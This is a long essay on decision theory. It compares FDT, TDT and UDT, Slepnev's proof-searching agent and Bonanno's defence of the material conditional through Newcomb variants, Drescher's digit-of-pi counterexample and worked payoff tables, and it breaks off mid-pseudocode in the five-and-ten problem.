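Yudkowsky and Soares want decision theories judged by how much utility their followers get. This standard is most controversial when the agent already knows what the predictor did. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and the predictor puts a million dollars in box B only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees the million dollars in box B. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, but FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, because if the agent's decision procedure took both boxes on seeing them full, box B would probably have been empty. Agents who would leave the $1,000 average about $990,000, and agents who would take it average about $11,000.

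Schwarz calls such advice insane. He imagines somebody who can avoid ruin by making a one-time payment of $1 to a blackmailer, and who will never face such a situation again. According to FDT, this person should refuse, because a person who refuses would probably not have been blackmailed. But this person has already been blackmailed and can no longer avoid that. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He also points out that among people who are already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do far better. FDT agents do better only if one also counts how seldom they get blackmailed, and even then they would do worse in an environment that punished FDT agents.

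In another of his cases, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he values existing even in misery. FDT therefore recommends having children, while a CDT agent in his place would decline and live more happily. A defender of FDT can reply that if FDT had recommended declining, the son would probably not have existed to enjoy the happier life. The same reasoning supports leaving the $1,000 in the transparent box, so people who reject it in that case will also reject it in this one.

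A reader of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* found a case in which even a TDT agent should prefer to submit a CDT program to play on its behalf. The submitted program will play a prisoner's dilemma against programs that run TDT and can read its code. Each TDT program is equally likely to face the submitted program or another TDT program. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. If the agent submits a CDT program, each TDT program's expected payoff is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 if the TDT programs all cooperate and 1 if they all defect. They therefore cooperate, and the CDT program gets 6. A submitted TDT program would cooperate and get 5. Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed success only for problems where the payoff depends on which decision an agent makes, whereas here it also depends on how the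 agent reaches that decision.

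## A valid inference that is not control

In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Drescher adapts the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem into a counterexample to Yudkowsky's definition of dependence. The agent can infer a digit of pi from its choice, although no choice could change the digit.

### The digit of pi

In Drescher's *Good and Real*, the predictor simulates the agent seeing $1,000,000 in the large box, and puts the money there if the simulated agent leaves the $1,000 in the small box. Drescher stresses in *All of Gary_Drescher's Comments + Replies* that the predictor simulates only this situation. So an agent that would take both boxes when the large one is full, but only the large one when it is empty, doesn't prove her wrong. It finds the large box empty, and she made no prediction about what it would do in that case.

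In the counterexample, the predictor uses two computations:

- D simulates the agent seeing $1,000,000 and outputs "true" if the agent takes only the large box. It never makes a mistake.
- E outputs "true" if a certain digit of pi is zero. The predictor picks the digit's position at random and tells the agent, but the digit is too far along for the agent to calculate. The agent gives zero a probability of 10%.

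The predictor fills the large box if exactly one of D and E outputs "true":

| What the agent would do on seeing $1,000,000 | Digit is zero | Digit is not zero |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box | Empty | Full |
| Take both boxes | Full | Empty |

Suppose the agent sees $1,000,000. If it assumes it takes only the large box, D is true, so E must be false and the digit is not zero. If it assumes it takes both, D is false, so E must be true and the digit is zero. Each choice settles E's exact output, so this is a case of full dependence. Under TDT, the agent must therefore imagine E changing whenever it imagines changing its own output.

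Drescher supposes that the agent badly wants the digit to be zero. TDT then recommends taking both boxes to get a zero, even though the agent has no choice about the digit. But the agent will go wrong even if it cares only about money. If the digit changes along with the choice, the large box is full whether the agent takes one box or both, so taking both looks $1,000 better. The model wrongly makes the digit depend on the choice. This cancels the effect of the simulation, so the model also leaves out how the box's contents depend on the choice.

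One reader thought the problem was only about wording. By Yudkowsky's definition, the acidity of water "depends" on the result of a litmus test because we can infer the acidity from the result, and nobody concludes that the test changes the water. Drescher replied that the word has a technical role in TDT, so an error about dependence leads to an error about what to do.

### What each policy earns

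In the discussion under the post, Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory (UDT), worked out the payoffs. He assumed that the agent takes both boxes whenever it finds the large one empty, because it can then win only the $1,000.

| Policy on seeing a full box | Digit is zero (10%) | Digit is not zero (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $900,100 |
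| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 |

His version also pays a $1 billion bonus if the digit is zero. The digit is zero 10% of the time under either policy, so the bonus adds $100 million to both averages and leaves one-boxing $799,100 ahead. An agent that wants the digit to be zero therefore has no extra reason to take both boxes.

Another reader pointed out that every two-boxer who sees a full box has a zero digit and leaves with $1,001,000. In the ordinary transparent problem with a perfect predictor, no two-boxer sees a full box, so the agent has no such group to join. In this version the group exists, and its members receive the most money. An agent looking at a full box might think it can join them by taking both boxes.

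Drescher answered that if the agent took both, the box would probably have been empty, even though the agent can see that it is full. He acknowledged that this raises the same dispute as the ordinary transparent problem. A causal decision theorist would reject his answer and take both boxes because they are already full. But she would agree that taking both doesn't make the digit zero, so she can accept his criticism of TDT's reasoning without sharing his view of the right choice. The rich two-boxers are a selected group, like the payers with sound houses in XOR blackmail, because two-boxers see a full box only when the digit happens to be zero.

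### Yudkowsky's two repairs

In his reply to Drescher, Yudkowsky suggested building a graph of mathematical facts, with arrows showing which facts make others true. "Exactly one of D and E is true" would be downstream of both D and E, so changing D would change that fact but not E. Yudkowsky found this intuitive but could not justify it. D's output is as fixed as E's, so a model that changes D contradicts mathematics as much as one that changes E.

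Drescher asked what "makes true" could mean here. If it means logical implication, the arrows might form loops, because two facts can imply each other. He later allowed that Pearl's methods might produce a graph without loops from an agent's probabilities for mathematical facts, but he still wasn't sure that it makes sense to ask what would hold if a mathematical fact were different. And if an agent could answer such questions in general, it could just ask whether its taking one box would put a million dollars in the box, and it would not need the rest of TDT. Wei Dai said this was basically the approach he had taken in UDT.

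Yudkowsky preferred a repair based on how the agent learns each fact. The agent has seen a full box, which is a physical effect of both computations, but has not proved that exactly one of D and E is true. The graph therefore has arrows from D and E to the box, and D varies with the agent's decision. Intervening on the decision changes D and the box but not E.

This removes the spurious dependence, but the agent still needs a probability for E. If it initially thought it was equally likely to take one box or both, seeing a full box leaves the chance of a zero digit at 10%. Taking one box is then worth $900,100 and taking both $101,000, as before. But if it was initially 99% sure that it would take both, seeing a full box raises the chance of a zero digit to about 92%. With that probability held fixed, taking one box is worth about $84,000 and taking both about $918,000. The agent then takes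 both because it expected to, even though it no longer believes that its choice affects the digit.

Drescher objected that there is no clear line between proof and observation. Suppose an agent gives a conjecture to an automatic theorem prover, which reports that the conjecture is true. The agent has learned a mathematical fact by looking at a screen. TDT presumably has to let the agent use that fact, or the theory will make worse mistakes. Now suppose the predictor has simulated the universe in enough detail to establish that its physical laws and starting conditions lead to a full box. She tells the agent this while it keeps its eyes shut. The agent now knows from a mathematical result that the box is full, which it could also have learned by looking.

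Yudkowsky suggested a more general principle, that a decision controls something only if the correlation between them arises without anyone having already computed the decision. Otherwise an agent's choice would seem to control almost anything. Suppose a machine simulates the agent, checks the weather, and reports that exactly one of "the agent takes one box" and "it is raining" is true. The agent could then infer the weather from its choice. Under Yudkowsky's principle, this inference doesn't show that the choice controls the weather, because the machine had to compute the decision before making its report. The principle also seems to apply to the agent with its eyes shut, since the predictor's simulation of the universe includes the agent's decision.

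Drescher also thought the repair was circular. It requires the agent to treat a fact differently if that fact depends on its decision, so it needs a definition of "depends". Yudkowsky's original definition does not apply, because it covers only dependence between computations, and the box is a physical object. The agent cannot use the graph to determine what depends on its decision either, because it has to know this before it can draw the arrows.

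Yudkowsky answered this by separating mathematical uncertainty from physical uncertainty. The agent supposes an output, works out what follows from it mathematically, and then traces the physical effects. It can infer in both directions at the mathematical stage, but only from cause to effect at the physical stage. Anything the agent learned by observing effects of its decision stays in the physical part of the model. Yudkowsky conceded that this needs a special rule, which he hoped would turn out to be a case of something more elegant.

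The circularity is less troubling when the agent can learn the physical arrows in the ordinary way, for example by finding that the predictor ran a simulation and then moved the money. But the agent still has to decide which computations in the predictor vary with its own decision. Drescher thought that making the repair precise would require solving the original problem of which facts to hold fixed.

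### Agent X

Yudkowsky noticed that the same repair matters in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an honest, infallible predictor tells an agent that the agent will make the same decision as Agent X. If X is a copy of the agent, TDT recommends cooperating. But X might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and the predictor could have simulated the agent, looked at the paper, and found that the agent's decision matched it.

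Yudkowsky thinks the agent should defect against the paper, because the word on it would be the same whatever the agent did. On his principle, the match does not give the agent control, because the predictor found the match by computing the agent's decision. The agent could treat X's decision as varying with its own if it could inspect the code of both programs and prove that their outputs match before knowing what they are.

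A reader replied that the reason for the match is irrelevant, because the predictor's statement rules out the outcomes in which the two decisions differ. With the payoffs from the twin version, this leaves $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, so the reader concluded that the agent should cooperate.

The inference is valid, but it doesn't show that cooperating would change the paper. If the agent knows that X is marked "Defect", the predictor's statement implies that the agent will defect. To suppose that it cooperates, the agent must drop either its belief that X is marked "Defect" or its belief in the predictor's statement. Cooperating looks worth $1,000,000 if it drops the belief about the mark, but if it drops the belief in the statement, cooperating is worth nothing and defecting is worth $1,000. The agent can't determine from the statement alone which belief to keep.

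A better argument for cooperating doesn't require the paper to change. An agent that would cooperate on hearing the statement can never truthfully be told it about a paper marked "Defect". The agent therefore loses nothing against such a paper by being willing to cooperate, and it does well against copies. Another reader suggested that this policy could do worse when the paper is marked "Cooperate", because an agent with a different policy might have avoided the match and earned more by defecting.

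To compare the two policies, suppose X is equally likely to be a copy of the agent, a paper marked "Cooperate" or a paper marked "Defect". The predictor makes the statement only when it would be true, and if X is a copy, it hears the statement too. An agent that hears nothing defects.

| Agent X | Agent cooperates if told of a match | Agent defects if told of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agent | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
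| Paper marked "Cooperate" | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000, after hearing nothing |
| Paper marked "Defect" | $1,000, after hearing nothing | $1,000 |
| Average | $667,000 | $334,333 |

Cooperating is better on average only because X might be a copy. If X is certainly a piece of paper, cooperating never gains anything, and it loses $1,000 when the paper is marked "Cooperate". The agent's policy affects which papers it hears about, not what is written on them.

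### Evaluating policies before looking

Updateless decision theory avoids the mistake about pi by choosing a policy without first taking the observation into account. *Towards a New Decision Theory* sets out Wei Dai's original version. For each possible output, the agent estimates how the programs that might describe the world would run if it gave that output. It then chooses the output with the highest expected utility, without explicitly revising its probabilities based on its input.

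In Drescher's problem, the agent uses the fact that the box is full to select which part of its policy to apply, but it still considers the possibilities in which the box is empty. It therefore never adds "exactly one of D and E is true" to its premises, so its choice implies nothing about the digit. It compares $900,100 with $101,000 and takes one box. Keeping those possibilities also removes the trouble with an agent that expected to take both boxes, because the digit keeps its original 10% chance of being zero.

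An agent that evaluates policies can still use what it learns. If it could calculate the digit, its best policy would be to take both boxes when the digit is zero and one box otherwise. D would simulate an agent that does the same calculation, so exactly one of D and E would always be true. The box would always be full, and the agent would average $1,000,100.

Policies can also do better than a blanket ban on certain inferences. A reader of *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* proposed that an agent should never infer one mathematical fact from another through a physical observation. Another reader responded with a game in which the agent picks 0, 1 or 2, and a computation it cannot carry out gives a hidden number from the same range. The payoff depends on the remainder when the sum of the two numbers is divided by 3: $1 for a remainder of 0, $10 for 1 and $100 for 2.

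Before the agent picks, a perfect predictor subtracts the pick she foresees from the hidden number, adds 3 if the result is negative, and shows the answer on a screen. An agent that may infer nothing about the hidden number from the screen can only guess, and averages $37. But an agent that always picks the number after the one on the screen, going back to 0 after 2, wins $100 every time:

| Hidden number | Screen | Pick | Remainder | Payoff |
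|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | $100 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | $100 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | $100 |

The agent's policy changes what appears on the screen, because the predictor takes the pick into account, and this lets the agent match its pick to the hidden number. If the screen shows 0 and the agent is going to pick 1, it can validly infer that the hidden number is 1. Forbidding that inference would cost the agent money, even though its pick does not change the hidden number and the inference gives it no control over that number.

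Someone who evaluates policies must still decide which mathematical facts to count as unknown. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor asks an agent for money after a coin lands one way. If the coin had landed the other way, she would have given the agent a larger sum, provided it would have paid when asked. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* discusses a variant that replaces the coin flip with whether the millionth digit of pi is even or odd. An agent that thinks the two equally likely will probably want to write a program that pays even after the program sees a proof that the outcome is the unfavorable one. Somebody who already knows the digit when writing the program has no such reason to make it pay.

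Drescher had a different worry about UDT. Wei Dai describes the transparent problem with a short program in which the predictor and the agent both call the same piece of code, so changing the agent's output also changes the prediction. Drescher wrote a rival program in which the predictor calls a separate piece of code that happens to give the same output. Changing the agent's output then doesn't change the prediction, so UDT recommends taking both boxes. The two programs have the same causal structure and give the same payoff for the agent's actual choice, differing only in what would happen if it chose otherwise.

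Wei Dai replied that a real agent would consider every possible program for the world, and use its memories and observations to work out which ones it was in. Another reader thought the program was part of the problem's description. Drescher answered, persuasively, that a description of the physical set-up leaves open what would happen if the agent chose differently, and that working this out is the main task of a decision theory. Evaluating policies stops the agent from treating the digit as something it can choose, but it does not determine whether the agent should let the prediction vary.

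### Choosing which facts to leave out

*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* quotes an earlier proposal by Drescher that the agent should choose which facts to use by looking at the results. The agent considers sets of facts it could omit when working out the consequences of its options. For each set, it asks which option it would choose and how well it would do. It adopts the set that gives the best result and repeats the evaluation until its choice of facts no longer changes.

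In the digit-of-pi case, this method might require the agent to omit the fact that the box is full. An agent that uses that fact, as TDT does, takes both boxes and averages $101,000, while one that omits it takes one box and averages $900,100. Because the method evaluates an inference by what happens to agents that rely on it, it doesn't first require a theory of which mathematical facts make others true.

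Yudkowsky objected that the agent must already have a decision theory to work out how well it would do. Suppose a CDT agent starts using the method at 7 a.m. It sees that predictors who examine it after 7 will respond to any change in its reasoning, so it decides to treat their predictions as varying with its choice. But a predictor who examined it at 6 has already acted, and by CDT's standards nothing the agent does now can affect her. It therefore still treats her prediction as fixed and takes both boxes. When it evaluates this arrangement again, it finds no reason to change it, so the process stops.

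An agent that starts with TDT would let both predictions vary. Each agent's choice of facts passes that agent's own test, but the two agents choose differently when they face the predictor who acted at 6. Yudkowsky therefore regarded the method as a test of whether a theory is self-consistent, and doubted that the method was a complete theory.

In the discussion that followed, Drescher called his proposal "too simpleminded to be correct", but he still wanted some criterion for comparing different kinds of counterfactual reasoning. He argued that people are probably not built to follow TDT, so they need a reason to adopt it, and that reason has to work even for someone whose choice has already been predicted.

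## Finding the dependence by proof

An agent that follows TDT or FDT needs a graph of what depends on its decision, and nobody has a general method for drawing one. Vladimir Slepnev designed an agent that searches for proofs about the utility of each act instead of using a graph. Any dependence that matters appears as a step in a proof.

### Slepnev's agent

Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes a world made of two computer programs. The program agent() returns a number that stands for an act. The program world() calls agent() and returns a payoff. Both are deterministic and the agent can read the code of both, so it has no physical facts left to learn. Newcomb's problem looks like this, where 1 means taking only the opaque box and 2 means taking both:

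```
world():
    box1 = 1000
    if agent() == 2: box2 = 0
    else:            box2 = 1000000
    if agent() == 2: return box2 + box1
    else:            return box2
```

The first call to agent() is the prediction and the second is the act. The agent then works as follows:

1. It goes through all formal proofs up to some maximum length, using standard axioms for arithmetic.
2. It keeps every theorem of the form "agent() = A implies world() = U", where A is an act and U is a payoff.
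3. When the search ends, it finds the theorem with the largest U and returns the A in that theorem.

In Newcomb's problem the proofs are short. If agent() = 2, then box2 is 0 and the program adds box1, so world() = 1,000. If agent() = 1, then box2 is 1,000,000 and the program adds nothing, so world() = 1,000,000. The agent returns 1. Neither proof uses any information about how the agent makes its decisions.

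An agent can't find the payoffs by running world(), because world() calls agent(), which would run world() again, and the process would never end. Slepnev's agent avoids this by checking only a finite list of proofs. If none of them proves a suitable theorem, it must fall back on a default, such as a random act.

### Why a material conditional works here

The "implies" in these theorems is the material conditional. The agent returns 1, so "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000,000,000" is true whatever the payoffs are. But the agent acts only on conditionals it can prove, and it can't prove that one.

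Suppose the agent could prove two different payoffs for taking both boxes, say $1,000 and $2,000. Taking both would then imply a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. With a few more lines, the agent could prove that taking both pays a billion dollars. That would be the highest payoff on its list of theorems, so it would take both boxes. But taking both implies a contradiction, so arithmetic would be inconsistent. Therefore, if arithmetic is consistent and the length limit leaves room for those extra lines, the agent finds at most one payoff for each act.

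The agent also gets the payoff in the best theorem, because it returns the act that the theorem mentions and so makes the first part of the conditional true.

By similar reasoning, the agent can't find out early in its search what it will do. If it proved that agent() = 1, it could prove that agent() = 2 is false, and then that agent() = 2 implies any payoff. Even after finding the two correct theorems, the agent can't infer its choice without knowing that no better theorem remains to be found. It could infer that if it knew its axioms were consistent, but Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. A proof that traced the whole search step by step would reveal the choice, but it would be longer than any proof the agent examines.

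An FDT agent may have to suppose that it gives an output it already knows is impossible. Slepnev's agent never has to, because it finishes comparing its options before it can prove which one it takes.

### The hidden predictor

In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision enters the program through visible calls to agent(). One reader pointed out that the agent could therefore replace each call with 1, run the program, do the same with 2, and pick the better result. Slepnev agreed that his method adds little in such cases. The method is useful when part of the world depends on the decision without containing a visible call to agent().

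Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, gives an example. The program world2() differs from world() only in the line that makes the prediction:

```
world2():
    box1 = 1000
    if agent2() == 2: box2 = 0
    else:             box2 = 1000000
    if agent() == 2:  return box2 + box1
    else:             return box2
```

The predictor is now a separate program, agent2(). It always computes the same output as agent(), but its code may look completely different. Suppose an agent varies only the visible call to agent() and treats box2 as some fixed amount b. It will go wrong, as the table shows:

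| | Value of one box | Value of both | Choice | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varies only the visible call | b | b + $1,000 | Both | $1,000 |
| Proves that agent2() = agent() | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One | $1,000,000 |

A proof-searching agent first proves that agent() and agent2() have the same output. When it then assumes that agent() = 1, it can infer that agent2() = 1 and that box2 holds the million.

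A third program, world3(action), makes the mistake more tempting. It is the same as world2() except that its last two lines use a variable called "action", and the agent learns that its decision will become the value of that variable:

```
world3(action):
    box1 = 1000
    if agent2() == 2: box2 = 0
    else:             box2 = 1000000
    if action == 2:   return box2 + box1
    else:             return box2
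```

The last two lines of the description show how the agent's decision affects the payoff. The description appears complete, but the decision matters just as much to the prediction, and the variable doesn't show that dependence. Nesov calls the tendency to favour the dependence written into the problem "explicit dependence bias".

His remedy is to remove the variable. The agent defines a new program, world3'(), that returns world3(agent()), and substitutes the code of world3 into it. The result is equivalent to world2(). It has no inputs, so nothing in it is marked as the part the agent controls, and the agent has to work out every dependence from the definitions of the two programs.

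Nesov extended this idea in the discussion of Slepnev's post. The world program might use agent1() for the act and agent2() for the prediction, while the agent knows its own code as agent3(). If the agent can prove that all three have the same output, it can choose just as well as before, even though its own code doesn't appear in the world program.

Soares and Fallenstein later described a version of UDT that searches for proofs about policies. They count it as an advantage that nobody has to locate the agent in its environment, because some proof identifies the agent's copies and shows what follows from their output, no matter how the environment contains the agent. That proof may be hard to find, but the rule for choosing stays simple.

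Proof also partly answers Drescher's objection that UDT's advice changes if the predictor calls separate code instead of the agent's own. A proof-searching agent treats the two cases alike if it can prove that the separate code matches its own. If the separate code just returns 1, the agent can't prove a match in time, and it treats the prediction as fixed. The agent's choice therefore still depends on which program correctly describes the world, which a proof search can't determine.

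A causal decision theorist would not accept that leaving out the prediction is a bias. In her view, the variable in world3 marks exactly what the agent can still influence, since the predictor has already acted. She can accept every theorem in the example, because none of them involves time or causation, but she rejects the rule of choosing the act with the best provable payoff.

### How a fixed program can depend on a choice

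Nesov argues that an agent can control world2() even though the program has no inputs and its code alone determines its output. The agent's output is just as fixed, but the agent doesn't know either output when it starts. It usually can't work out whether a statement about its own decision is true, yet it can make the statement true or false by deciding. Anything that follows from such a statement is then also up to the agent.

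In a discussion of the transparent-box problem, Nesov gave a general definition in which A depends on B if assuming an additional fact about B allows an inference about A. The dependence can run through several steps. If the prediction depends on the output of agent2(), and that output depends on the agent's decision, then the agent controls the prediction by choosing its decision, without any of these changing from one value to another.

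This is close to Yudkowsky's definition of dependence between computations, but it applies to anything the agent can reason about. It is just as permissive. If the agent could take as a premise that the box is full, the digit of pi in Drescher's example would depend on the choice. Slepnev's agent avoids that mistake because it reasons only from the two programs and doesn't add observations to its axioms.

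The definition makes it much easier to show that one fact depends on another than to show that it does not. A single inference from B to A is enough to establish a dependence. But an agent that fails to find one may have stopped looking too early.

Suppose an agent in world2() has not yet noticed that agent2() matches its own code. If it assumes that it takes both boxes, the payoff could still be $1,000 or $1,001,000, depending on the prediction. The agent can't rule out that its decision determines the prediction in a way it hasn't found. With more searching, it might prove that agent2() = agent(). The prediction depended on the decision even while the agent had no reason to think so.

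In one case Nesov describes, complete knowledge of B gives complete knowledge of A, so no third fact C can add anything about A once the agent knows B. For example, after the agent proves that agent2() = agent(), the assumption that it takes both boxes fixes the payoff at exactly $1,000. If the agent's axioms are consistent, learning how agent2() works or who wrote it can't change that figure.

Full dependence is therefore a useful sign that the agent hasn't overlooked anything, and Slepnev's design uses it. The agent needs theorems that give exact payoffs. If it can neither calculate what agent2() returns nor prove that agent2() and agent() return the same value, it has no such theorem for either act. It then has to use its default, which may be a bad choice, but it will not mistake a dependent prediction for a fixed one.

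### One comparison is enough

The agent doesn't need to know everything that follows from its decision. In world2(), this one theorem is sufficient:

(agent() = 1 implies world2() = 1,000,000) and (agent() = 2 implies world2() = 1,000)

Nesov calls such a theorem a moral argument because a proof of it justifies an act. The theorem joins two conditionals, one for each act. Since the agent takes only one of the acts, the conditional about the other is true only because its antecedent is false. The conditional about the act the agent takes is informative, and the agent determines the payoff by taking that act.

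Infinitely many other theorems follow from each assumption about the decision. For example, if agent() = 1, then the output of agent2() is odd and the payoff is divisible by 64. The agent can ignore all of them. It needs to infer the prediction from its decision only because it can't work out the payoffs otherwise.

The agent may not need to finish its search either. In the discussion of Slepnev's post, Nesov suggested that an agent could act as soon as it had proved a payoff for each of two acts and seen which was larger. This saves time, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that if an agent acts on the first proofs it finds, its choice can depend on the order of its search, since some proofs about an act are correct only because the agent doesn't take it.

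A larger limitation is that agents can seldom prove an exact payoff. Slepnev warned that his method fails even when an agent applies it to a different agent. It works for the prisoner's dilemma between exact copies because both players' choices are outputs of the same program. If the players' payoffs differ slightly, they no longer run the same program, and each has to predict the other. To prove that the second player will cooperate, the first would have to prove that the second's search will not find something better, which again requires a proof that the axioms are consistent.

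Nesov tried to extend the method to cases where the agent can't prove an exact payoff. His agent could use theorems of the form "X and agent() = A imply world() = U", where X is an unproved assumption, and give more weight to theorems with a shorter X. Slepnev noticed that X could be "false", which is very short and implies every payoff.

Another reader suggested drawing the assumptions from a fixed list of facts that the agent is uncertain about, and giving each a probability. Take a predictor that is right 99% of the time, and let "error" be the fact that it makes a mistake on this occasion. The agent can prove a payoff for each combination:

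| | No error (99%) | Error (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

These are the averages that favoured one box in the original Newcomb calculation. Proof supplies the four payoffs, and probability covers what the agent can't prove. But the calculation uses the same 1% error rate for both acts, which is right only if errors don't depend on the decision. If the predictor made most of its mistakes about one-boxers, the figures would be wrong. Failing to find a connection between the error rate and the decision doesn't confirm that they are independent.

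### Bonanno's defence of the material conditional

In *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, the economist Bonanno (2020) also argues that an agent can choose using material conditionals, but his agent doesn't search for proofs. Instead, it has beliefs about which possible worlds might be the actual one. Each world includes the agent's surroundings, its act and the outcome. The agent believes a conditional if it is true in every world the agent considers possible.

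In his example, Bob wants a hot shower in an Italian hotel. The left tap has no label and the right tap is marked "c", which he takes to mean "cold". It actually stands for "caldo", Italian for "hot".

| Left tap gives | Right tap gives | Bob turns | Water | Does Bob think this possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Cold | Left | Hot | Yes |
| Hot | Cold | Right | Cold | Yes |
| Cold | Hot | Left | Cold | No |
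| Cold | Hot | Right | Hot | No |

Bob believes "if I turn the left tap, I will get hot water", because it is true in both worlds he considers possible. He does not believe "if I turn the right tap, I will get hot water", because it is false in the second row. He turns the left tap and gets cold water. His choice is still rational, since the mistake is in his belief about the plumbing.

This works only because Bob thinks he might turn either tap. Bonanno assumes more generally that an agent who is still deciding must consider every available act possible. Each conditional then has at least one world where its first part is true, and those worlds determine whether the agent believes it. If Bob were already certain that he would turn the left tap, only the first row would remain, and he would believe every conditional about the right tap. Slepnev's agent meets a similar requirement without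 a separate assumption, because its design prevents it from proving in time that it will not take a given act.

Bonanno also forbids the agent to assign probabilities to its current act. *The Happy Dance Problem* shows what can happen without this rule. Suppose an agent may receive $1,000. If it does, it can do a happy dance, which it would pay $100 to avoid. Dancing does not affect whether it gets the money. The agent assigns a 50% probability to getting no money, 40% to getting the money and dancing, and 10% to getting the money and not dancing.

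To evaluate the policy of dancing, the agent assumes the material conditional "if I get the money, I dance". This removes only the 10% where it gets the money and does not dance, so the chance of money becomes 40 in 90 and the policy is worth 4/9 × $900 = $400. To evaluate not dancing, it assumes "if I get the money, I do not dance". This removes the 40% where it gets the money and dances, so the chance of money falls to 10 in 60 and the policy is worth about $167. The agent decides to dance because refusing seems to make the money less likely. This dependence is spurious. It arises because each conditional is true whenever there is no money, so assuming it can only remove worlds where the money comes.

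### What Bonanno's agent holds fixed

Bonanno's theory relies mainly on the further assumption that if an agent thinks it might take one act in certain surroundings, it must think it might take any other act in the same surroundings. When it uses probabilities, it must also give the surroundings the same probability whichever act it assumes, though the outcomes may vary. For example, an agent might be 70% sure that it has a gene that makes smoking cause cancer. Its chance of cancer is then 70% if it smokes and zero if it does not, but its chance of having the gene is 70% either way.

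Bonanno says that this independence assumption rules out the belief that the opaque box will be full if the agent takes one box and empty if it takes both. It also rules out the belief that a twin will cooperate if and only if the agent does. His agent therefore takes both boxes and defects against its twin. Slepnev's agent uses the same kind of conditional but takes one box and cooperates. The material conditional is enough for both agents, but only because something else has already determined which facts can vary with the choice. Slepnev's agent relies on what it can prove from the programs, while Bonanno's relies on an assumption about its surroundings.

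Bonanno defends the assumption by arguing that an agent that treats its own choice as evidence will keep changing its mind. He adapts an example by the philosopher Andy Egan, in which Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but would rather live with them than die. He is confident that he is not one, so he plans to press the button. A friend then tells him about a study in which every psychopath was just as confident of not being one. If 1% of people are psychopaths and 5% of the others share this confidence, the chance that Paul is a psychopath is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%, so he decides not to press the button.

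The friend then reads that all the psychopaths in the study chose to press a fake button. Paul's new plan is therefore evidence that he is not a psychopath, so pressing looks safe again. Bonanno concludes that an agent should treat neither its beliefs nor its choice as evidence.

The example is a good reason to be wary of an agent that revises its beliefs each time its plan changes, but a weaker reason to hold a prediction fixed. Slepnev's agent assumes each possible output once, derives a payoff from it and compares the results. It never treats a provisional plan as evidence, so it avoids the cycle of revisions. It lets the prediction vary because agent2() computes the same thing as agent(), and Bonanno's example contains no such computation.

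The independence assumption is more convincing when it stops an agent from reasoning backwards from an act to its motives. In a card game that Bonanno adapts from earlier philosophers, Pete has $1,000 and must decide whether to quit or play. If he plays, he doubles his money with a higher card than his opponent's and otherwise loses everything. The deck has three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Pete holds the 1 and his opponent holds the 2. Zack has seen the opponent's card but not Pete's, and he knows Pete is too sensible to play a losing card, so he writes down, "If Pete plays he will win."

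Zack has good grounds for his note, but Pete would lose $1,000 by acting on it. Zack thinks Pete might play only if he holds the 3. If Pete had such beliefs about himself while deciding, he would violate the independence assumption. Krzyżanowska calls conditionals that mislead a deliberating agent "deliberationally useless" in *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals* (2020). She thinks many other conditionals of the same grammatical form are helpful, and uses the inference behind a conditional to explain the difference.

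Once Bob has decided on the left tap and is reaching for it, he no longer thinks he might turn the right one, so the material conditional "if I turn the right tap, I will get hot water" now counts as something he believes, although he has learned nothing new about the plumbing. Bonanno therefore stops using material conditionals once the agent has decided. If Bob then says "if I were to turn the right tap, I would get cold water", Bonanno takes him to be restating what he believed before he chose.

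## False predictions about acts not taken

An agent that can work out that it won't take an option can also derive false predictions about what would happen if it did. Sometimes those predictions are the only reason it doesn't take the option. Slepnev's agent guards against this by comparing its options before it can prove which one it takes, and Bonanno's agent does so by no longer using material conditionals once it has decided.

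### Inferring an act's value from choosing it

The earlier example of an agent that misjudges an option by supposing it chose that option comes from Drescher, whom Yudkowsky quotes in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. In Drescher's version, the agent can choose any act from A1 to A7, and each act is worth its number. The agent knows that it always picks the best act, so when it supposes that it chooses A6, it infers that A6 must be worth at least 7.

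The inference would be good after the decision. If the agent forgot what it had chosen, and a reliable witness told it "A6", it should conclude that it had rated A6 at least as highly as A7. Before the decision, the inference contradicts the known value of A6, which is 6, and from that contradiction the agent can derive any value for A6.

Drescher agreed that TDT avoids this mistake and said he had only wanted to show that a theory of counterfactuals must specify what it holds fixed. In this case, the agent should stop assuming that it always picks the best act.

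Wei Dai thought the agent could still use that assumption for some purposes. For example, a second agent with very similar code might be about to make the same decision. If the first agent supposes that it chooses A6, it should predict that the second will too, presumably because A6 looks best to both. In Wei Dai's original version of UDT, the agent can use the assumption while it predicts outcomes, then drop it before calculating their utility.

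### The five-and-ten problem

In the five-and-ten problem, a false prediction brings about the choice that makes it true. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. *Embedded Agency* describes the problem with two programs that can refer to each other's code:

```
universe():
    if agent() == 10: return 10
    if agent() == 5:  return 5

agent():
    search for proofs of sentences of the form
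        "(agent() = 5 implies universe() = x) and
         (agent() = 10 implies universe() = y)"
    if a proof is found with x > y: return 5
    else:                           return 10
```

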